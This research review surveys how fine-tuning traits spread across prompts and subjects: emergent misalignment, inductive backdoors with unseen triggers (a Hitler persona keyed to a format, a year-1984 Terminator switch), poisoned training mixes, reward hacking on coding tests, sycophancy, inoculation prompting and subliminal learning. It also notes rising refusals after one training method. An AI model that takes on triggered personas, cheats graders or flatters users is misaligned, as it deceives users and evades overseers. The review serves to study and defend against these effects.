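A fine-tuned model's answers to some questions hardly change, so a single rate can wrongly suggest that the model has become bad at everything. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that average harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 after fine-tuning. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, deception rose in every model, but help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons never rose by more than 0.176. Rao and colleagues found that their models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but changed little on a standard test of willingness to help with harmful requests.

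Sometimes one question accounts for much of the effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) prompted other researchers to discuss this point. One reported that models trained on variants of the insecure code clearly misbehaved on a question about gender roles, and considered this enough to show that the effect exists. Another replied that readers who see an overall rate of 10 percent will assume the model is more broadly misaligned than it is.

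A trained trait seems to spread more easily across subjects than across tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares tasks such as tutoring and critique across several subjects. Models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved on tutoring questions in other subjects much more than models trained on bad critiques did. Misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed but the task stayed the same, and fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. If flattery works this way, a model trained to praise business plans would be more likely to flatter the user in a code review, which also asks for feedback, than when answering a factual question about business.

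### Judges, answer length and harmless oddities

Part of the measured effect comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores that fall exactly on a threshold. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

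Harmless but strange data can produce similar rates of misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on answers about excrement. Afterward, 5.9 percent and 4.5 percent of the models' coherent answers were misaligned, respectively. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. By contrast, the good answers that Domingues and colleagues used as a control had almost no effect. The oddity of the data may explain the difference. Because strange but harmless data can have this effect, a few percent of bad answers is weak evidence that a model has learned to be malicious.

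It is also unclear how much bad intentions matter. Early experiments suggested that training on insecure code does no harm if the data give an innocent reason for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contradicts this. It reports misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.3 percent for insecure code, over three training runs each measured at two points, and 4.5 to 8 percent for an "educational" version of the data. The margins of error overlap, so the educational version may be no worse, but it shows no sign of being safer.

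Hao and Andrews found another source of inflated misalignment rates when they read the answers themselves. They had fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including fiction and database queries. The judge marked many answers as misaligned because the model had kept the style of its training data, for example by replying to a serious question with a database query. When a beginner planned to go scuba diving alone, a model trained on fiction replied with long, rambling comic prose. After the researchers described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such cases, the rates fell considerably, and only traces of misalignment remained on certain kinds of questions.

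Whether to exclude these answers depends on what a study measures. When a model responds to a request for help with a database query, a trained habit has clearly carried over to unrelated material, even though the answer isn't malicious. A developer who wants to know how far a trait spreads should count it.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, forty safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. These results were misleading because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model a second time, and the apparent rapid reversal largely disappeared. They conclude that the effect is real but more fragile than earlier work implied.

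### Bird names, biographies and unseen triggers

Harmless training data can have broad effects. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples. In each one, a user asks for the name of a bird species and the model gives a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. After three passes over the data, the model often answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

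Two other datasets had similar effects. After training on the German names of cities that now belong to Poland or the Czech Republic, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. After training to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers also repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effects aren't limited to GPT-4.1.

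Betley and colleagues also created the Hitler facts that Berczi and colleagues later put in prompts. Fine-tuning on 90 of them made the model adopt a Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave the facts a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary instructions and good answers, which made up 97 percent of the data. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when a question had that format and normally otherwise. The facts would have passed even a very thorough safety audit, according to the summary of Qureshi's mid-2026 interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers.

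A trigger can change a model's behavior even if it never appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator. When the prompt said that the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous Terminator's goals instead. No training example mentioned that year or those goals, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the films.

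Another experiment used strings of digits with a number hidden at a fixed position. The string 57201609, for example, contains 16, which was the signal to act as the sixteenth US president, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model would respond correctly to their numbers. Some training runs failed, but in the successful ones, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass over the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the model had learned a general rule.

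Betley and colleagues offer no general theory that would predict such results from the data. They chose datasets that they thought might have such effects, so the experiments show that training on harmless data can have wide effects, but not how often it does. The effects in the German and Israeli cases are also closer to the training data than those in the bird-name case, since a model that learns to prefer all things Israeli is still favoring the country it was trained on.

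### Good conduct learned from health conversations

Good behavior can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, using identical data for 95 percent of it. For the other 5 percent, they kept one model on standard data and trained the other on conversations about health, rewarding good conduct such as admitting uncertainty or correcting a false claim.

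The researchers then compared the models on 19 tests that weren't about health. The model with the health conversations did better on 17 of them, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. One test showed a significant decline. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points, but it varied a great deal:

| Test (higher is better) | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
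| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| General alignment questions | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Test for emergent misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The large improvement in coding is more impressive, because a conversation about medicine and a programming task have little in common on the surface. But both may call for honesty. A model that has learned to admit that it can't verify a medical study might also admit that it can't pass a test honestly. In that case, honesty has spread to new subjects, and there is less reason to call the improvement spillover into other traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests and training data may share such underlying tendencies, and consider this part of their hypothesis.

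A broader version of the training covered 15 traits in 12 areas of life and improved scores on 44 of 53 tests, by an average of 9.1 points. To check whether the conversations alone caused this, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good conduct improved on seven. The reward therefore matters, although the researchers ran this control only for the broad version.

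The broader training also had effects it didn't aim at. Refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent on everyday conversations and from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests. The increase on the alignment tests may account for part of the gains, but the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model refused. Its score on a difficult software engineering test rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. The average gain on tests built from real user traffic was smaller, at 3.6 points.

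Narrow training on bad behavior had less effect on this model's general behavior after its reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on bad medical advice made its medical answers much worse, as intended, but lowered its score on general alignment questions by only 7 points, compared with 46 for a model that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model had none of that training, some of the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

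### From animal breeding to human equality

Training on good data can also make a model's behavior worse in a small area while leaving the rest almost unchanged. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers about situations where choosing by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models questions about people, where choosing by sex would be discriminatory. Before training, 0.6 to 3.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. Afterward, 29.2 to 51.1 percent were.

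The table shows how little the breeding examples affected other tests in two of the models:

| Misaligned answers (%) | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human equality | 1.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Physical safety | 6.3 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 11.7 |
| The eight standard questions | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
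| Safe questions that sound dangerous | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmless questions styled as attacks | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A company that ran only the general tests would have found almost nothing wrong. The effect isn't fully confined, since the rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose by a few points in both models. Llama's answers about physical safety improved, which was also unintended.

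Bakman and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of data. Training on advice to keep and share research data raised the share of misaligned answers about users' privacy from at most 2.4 percent to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent. Training on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, made advice about human safety worse by about 11 points in the Qwen models and 6 in the Llama models.

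The breeding questions and the equality questions differ greatly in meaning but are similar in form. A language model wrote each training example together with a test question that invited the same behavior where it didn't belong, so the two often share a structure and some vocabulary. When the researchers reworded the privacy questions, misaligned answers became less common but remained well above the original level. Shared wording therefore explains only part of why the behavior carries over.

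Narrow training data can also affect a model's behavior elsewhere when nobody designed the data for that purpose. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a widely used training set. In each one, the model has to choose between options, for example by saying which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these examples were more likely than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples to give discriminatory answers to questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid.

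General safety training with up to 4,000 safe answers on other subjects left the privacy effect largely intact, but 50 good answers about privacy brought it down to about its original level. Adding such targeted answers is practical only for a developer who already knows where the problem is.

Both the breeding data and the bird names are harmless, yet only the bird names changed the model's whole character. This may be because the breeding answers fit the default persona, since an ordinary assistant would explain which calves to keep, while a modern assistant that knows only archaic bird names is much harder to imagine. But the two studies used different models, amounts of training and tests, and neither tried the other's data.

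### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why the effects of fine-tuning are sometimes broad and sometimes confined. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that misalignment spreads to questions that the original model already represents similarly to the training data. They averaged a model's activations for the training questions and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test questions were from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to more distant questions tended to be less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score.

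A developer could use such a measurement to identify vulnerable questions before training. The figure overstates how well the measurement would work for a single question, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the best layer of each network. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict the scores of individual questions, and their predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

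The format of the training data affects how far a trait spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and made similar changes to other datasets. Changing the format alone cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Flattery in a developer's training data might therefore spread less if the flattering replies appeared as spreadsheet comments rather than as chat, the form most later questions will take.

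Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, that is, as the model learned the data more thoroughly. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the more strongly a model shows a trait on the original subject, the more strongly it shows that trait on new ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules to find one that taught the narrow behavior equally well with less harm elsewhere, but none made a meaningful difference. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* did produce narrow misalignment, but only by adding a term to the training loss that penalized wider changes.

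### What these experiments leave open about prompts

A study that only trains models can't show whether training was necessary. The fine-tuning results alone would not have revealed that the Hitler facts also have their effect when placed in a prompt, while the bird names don't. That difference still needs a fairer test, because Berczi and colleagues used at most 90 examples in the prompt, and all 208 from the training data would easily fit in a modern context window.

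Some of these studies used prompts, but mostly to test models that were already trained. Bakman and colleagues placed 2 to 32 good answers about the sensitive subject in the prompt, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers in nearly every case. A general reminder that good behavior depends on context helped a little with privacy and sometimes made answers on the other subjects worse. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told their models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health tests fell by 25 points for the model with standard training and by 12 for the one trained on good conduct. These results show that prompts and training can work against each other, but not how far a trait would have spread if it had been taught only through a prompt.

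Li and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by testing models fine-tuned on insecure code against the original models, which were given either an evil system prompt or eight demonstrations of evil answers. Across four models, the average evil score was 49.9 with the system prompt, 27.7 after fine-tuning and 17.5 with the demonstrations. Only the fine-tuned models' answers became consistently less evil with distance from the insecure code. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment differs from adopting a generally evil persona.

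The design of the comparison favors that conclusion. The system prompt asked for evil behavior in every context, and the demonstrations answered the eight standard questions, which cover various subjects unrelated to code. There was little reason to expect either effect to fade with distance from code that the prompted models had never seen. A fairer test would put the insecure code in the prompt and measure distance from those examples. The confined case could be tested the same way, by showing a model that hasn't been fine-tuned several hundred answers about breeding cattle and then asking it an unrelated question, such as whom to hire.

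## Traits trained under one system prompt that appear under others

Companies sometimes train a model with a system prompt in place, for example to teach it a character that users can switch on. The trait can persist without that prompt. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins in only one optional personality, but the habit appeared across ChatGPT. In experiments on small models, a trait tended to appear only under its training prompt if that prompt set a character very different from the model's default persona. Developers can also use a training prompt to suppress an unwanted trait, but the trait often returns when a later prompt resembles the training prompt.

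### The goblin habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. Mentions of the creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so on average its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

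The Nerdy system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and the parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures. But the company had also strengthened this personality with reinforcement learning. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

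This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute increase could still be much smaller without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 2 to 8 percent, and the rate without it started 78 times lower, the rate without it would have risen only from about 0.03 to 0.1 percent. Most users would not notice that change, but across a product as large as ChatGPT it would still add many mentions of goblins.

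OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made the habit worse. Reinforcement learning rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

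The loop also makes the cause harder to isolate. If answers written under the Nerdy prompt later served as examples for the ordinary assistant, then OpenAI directly trained the ordinary assistant to mention goblins, and the habit didn't have to spread between prompts by itself. The parallel rise during training is better evidence of spread, but OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" it. OpenAI analyzed the training after the fact and didn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward. Outsiders can't check the analysis because it relies on private conversations and training records.

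To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI also added an instruction to avoid goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues studied the goblin habit in a controlled experiment. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' solutions to mathematics problems, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each model on one behavior at a time under one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant.", characters such as an angel and an amnesiac, and the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

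Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They put 10,000 web texts after the prompt $s$ and averaged the model's activations at the last token of the input, which gave a vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ for each layer $\ell$. They did the same with no added system prompt, written $s_\emptyset$. The distance is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\big)\right],$$

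where $L$ is a set of middle layers. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction at every layer.

The further a training prompt was from the default persona, the more the trained behavior dropped under other prompts. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation between distance and this drop was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for very roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. The researchers say that distance can be used to rank training prompts, but not to predict how far a particular behavior will spread.

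The persona hierarchy model is a proposed explanation for why traits trained under one system prompt appear under others. According to this model, a default persona influences a language model's answers under every prompt, and each prompt adds a local persona. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads to other prompts. Training under an unusual character mostly changes the local persona.

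An experiment on the models' activations fits this explanation. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either at the beginning of the input, which contains the system prompt, or at the fixed tokens that open the assistant's reply. Replacing activations at the beginning removed more of a behavior that had stayed with its prompt, while replacing them at the opening tokens removed more of a behavior that had spread. For example, replacing them at the opening tokens lowered cheating from 72 to 46 percent in the model trained as a helpful assistant. Those tokens are the same under every system prompt, so a change that acts there can affect any conversation.

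### Earlier training

In these small models, the goblin habit hardly spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, unlike at OpenAI. When Zhao and colleagues taught the habit using only the prompt's first line, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. OpenAI's models were much larger, were trained with reinforcement learning, and had been through many rounds of training. Another experiment suggests that this training history could matter.

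The researchers taught Qwen3-4B a behavior with no system prompt, and then under a distinctive one. The table shows how often the behavior appeared under other prompts.

| Behavior | Taught with no system prompt (%) | Taught under a distinctive prompt (%) | Taught with no system prompt, then under a distinctive one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 |
| Confirming wrong solutions | 52.3 | 46.1 | 70.8 |
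| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5 | 27.0 | 71.0 |

When a fresh model was taught the goblin trait under a distinctive system prompt, the trait barely appeared under other prompts. After the earlier training, the same teaching raised its rate under other prompts by about 22 points. The effect can also extend to a different behavior. Goblin training with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of sycophancy learned later under other prompts from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

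If this also holds for large models, the first few mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's ordinary training data could have made the effects of later Nerdy training spread further. A developer who adds a flattering character to a model that already flatters a little by default may therefore find that the flattery spreads further than a test on a fresh model would predict.

The researchers also deliberately moved prompts toward the default persona. They trained Qwen under the Nerdy line to answer 8,000 web texts as it would with no system prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Cheating learned afterward under that line spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points. But the goblin habit stayed mostly confined to its prompt, and its narrowness only fell from 61.9 to 51.3, so something other than distance must also tie a trait to its prompt. Perhaps goblins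 are such an odd thing to mention that the model learns to associate them with the exact wording of the prompt.

### A penalty for changing the default persona

Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep behaviors with their training prompts. To the ordinary training loss they added a penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big],$$

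where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model's answers without a system prompt move away from the original ones. It places no direct limit on what the model does under the training prompt.

In Qwen3-4B trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Cheating under other prompts fell from 69.5 to 10.7 percent, and in Llama it fell from 87.1 to 24.5 percent, so some spread remained. The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, yet it also reduced how far the traits spread to characters such as a noir detective. This is some of the best evidence that traits spread through the default persona.

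The researchers used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader wrongly accepted a test function that the model had written itself. The table gives the range of results under four system prompts, one of which told the model not to cheat.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Answers that cheated (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37–43 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55 | 43–45 |
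| With a penalty for changes under the training prompt | 0 | 39–42 |
| With a penalty for changes under no system prompt | 0–0.2 | 43–45 |

Here the penalty stopped the model from cheating even under the training prompt, rather than confining the cheating to that prompt. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and the penalty made it less likely to try cheating. Fine-tuning on examples of cheating teaches the behavior even if the model was unlikely to try it.

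### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses a training prompt to keep a trait from spreading. Suppose the eight replies about business plans contain useful financial advice as well as flattery, and the developer wants the model to learn only the advice. The developer adds an instruction to every training example telling the model to praise the plan however bad it is, then removes the instruction before deployment. The original model would already flatter the user when given this instruction, so the flattery in the examples requires little change to the weights.

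Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without an added instruction, the model later used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

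The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code, on cheating at harmless tasks, or on unpopular tastes in art and music greatly reduced misaligned answers afterward. The models still learned the narrow behaviors. A prompt that only said users often ask for code did not reduce misaligned answers, so the wording has to describe the trait.

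A prompt can also work when it describes the trait only indirectly. After Qwen2.5-7B had been taught that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob." worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of unwanted behavior: cheating on coding tests, sycophancy, rude replies, and a false rule for rating restaurant reviews. Prompts that brought out the behavior more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one. This comparison didn't work for Qwen 2 base, which ignored the instructions, although some of the prompts still reduced its cheating.

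In the sycophancy experiments, most prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. Most prompts that told it to praise the user reduced praise but not this agreement. Small differences in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

A model that stops agreeing with a false claim may still not correct it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a version of the mathematics task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts, inoculation rarely led models to reject the user's wrong answer and give the right one.

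Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent in its production reinforcement learning. Inoculation did much worse in the programming experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where it left cheating at 23 to 45 percent and lost most of the gain in accuracy. However, that experiment measured cheating itself, while Anthropic's figure is for the wider misbehavior that follows from learning to cheat.

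It is also unclear how specific the prompt has to be. Mallen, who worked with Wichers, notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the best prompts in their own supervised fine-tuning described the exact form of cheating. A developer can write a prompt that specific only after finding out how the model will misbehave.

### Confinement by any fixed prompt

Some of the apparent success of inoculation may depend little on the prompt's meaning. Any sentence repeated in every training example can become a trigger for a trait, as the markers around the Hitler facts did. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils. In five of the seven, training with at least one irrelevant prompt partly suppressed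 a trait when they tested the model without that prompt.

Ordinary inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well. Replacing a single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings usually brought back much of the wanted trait, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted one. The researchers still believe that when the method works well, it does so mainly by targeting the unwanted trait. They ran each condition only once and mostly used small models, so individual results could be due to chance.

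Training a trait under one system prompt doesn't always confine it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a system prompt that gave only a session number. The model gave misaligned answers 57.1 percent of the time with that number and 48.8 percent without it. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts suppressed unwanted behavior much less than relevant ones.

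A study that trains a model under one system prompt and tests it under another may underestimate how much the model learned. Riché and Warncke found that emergent misalignment looked weaker when they trained with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." Both prompts are bland, and few people would expect the difference between them to matter.

### Cues that bring the trait back

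A system prompt can often still bring out an inoculated trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the earlier mix of specially formatted Hitler facts and ordinary examples, and tested it on questions in that format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers also trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never adopted the persona without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100 percent of the time with the training prompt.

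Other prompts also brought back the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90 percent of answers from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. A different inoculation prompt described answers that a well-known person of the twentieth century might give. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. The wording of the inoculation prompt can therefore determine whether the trait has a few predictable triggers or many strange ones.

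Models trained on insecure code and inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers when a new system prompt called them truth-seeking or honest. They did so especially often under a prompt to offend the politically correct and reflect the tone of a post, which resembled the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior. Of these prompts, only the openly malicious one had such an effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in inoculated models.

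This kind of carryover is harder to foresee than a trait that appears everywhere. Neither the training nor the later prompt would cause it alone, so a developer who tested each separately would find nothing wrong.

Like inoculation, mixing harmful training data with harmless data can produce a model that seems aligned on standard questions but gives misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversations. The model seemed aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as Python code. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers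 were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A similar cue may help explain the disagreement over insecure code written for "educational" purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question included an educational excuse like those in the training data. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

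### Weaker triggers

The triggers are weaker when the training data is closer to the model's own behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, the same prompt later produced misalignment in 21.6 percent of answers. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. Training on self-written answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

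Training on examples that include written reasoning also seems to reduce misalignment. With the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after ordinary training and 3.1 percent after training on examples that included the reasoning behind each wrong answer. The reasoning often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which may make bad intentions a less likely explanation for it. But the rate was still only 6.3 percent when the reasoning was removed from the same examples, so most of the improvement came from something else about them.

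Another approach is to show the model how to respond when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 5 percent of the examples showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training, and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six pairs of traits, including French with capital letters and self-introduction with sycophancy, the unwanted trait appeared less under other prompts than it did after ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average.

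Repeating the clean examples helped even with the usual inoculation prompt, but varied prompts helped more. The method depends on identifying clean examples correctly. When the researchers included some flawed examples among the clean ones, the unwanted trait spread much more. The models also still showed the trait when directly prompted for it.

Inoculation can also work without a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate LoRA on the unwanted trait. They kept it attached and frozen while they trained the model on the mixed data, then removed it. This method can inoculate against traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training data were French answers written in a cipher that the model didn't know. An inoculation prompt failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, but with the adapter, the model learned to speak French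 without reliably picking up the cipher.

The simplest version of the adapter also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompts did. But it kept less of the wanted trait, and the versions that kept more of the trait left more triggers.

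## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

A model can acquire a trait from training data even if readers cannot find the trait in the data. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the standard example, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to name the cat as its favorite animal. Models given such lists in a prompt have failed to identify the animal the first model was told to love, but it is still unclear whether reading the lists changes a model's own preferences.

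### Cats and lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and later studies mostly follow their procedure. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, carried it out in five steps:

1. They gave a model, called the teacher, a system prompt telling it to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continued thousands of short number sequences.
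3. The researchers kept 10,000 answers that contained nothing but three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on these answers without the cat prompt.
5. They asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers containing "cat" rose from 9.5 to 39.0 percent at the best training setting.

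A list of numbers could still contain a clue to the trait. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) therefore also uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the sequences for such associations, including 18 for the hours a cat sleeps in a day.

Paraphrases of ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favorite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The increase for eagles was 11.1 points. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the one for owls could be due to chance.

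Flattery can also spread through data chosen in this indirect way. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured how much a system prompt demanding sycophancy strengthened a small model's preference for the preferred reply, and kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs. Training on these pairs made five models more sycophantic than training on random pairs did. Earlier work with this method found that the selected pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but a visible trace of flattery in replies is harder to rule out than a trace of cats in numbers.

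### Why a shared starting model helps

A student's training loss is lowest when it continues number sequences exactly as the teacher did. The teacher was an ordinary model prompted to love cats, so the student can match it by behaving as if that prompt were always there. A student that does this will also say that it loves cats. But it could learn only which numbers come up more often, without changing which animals it prefers.

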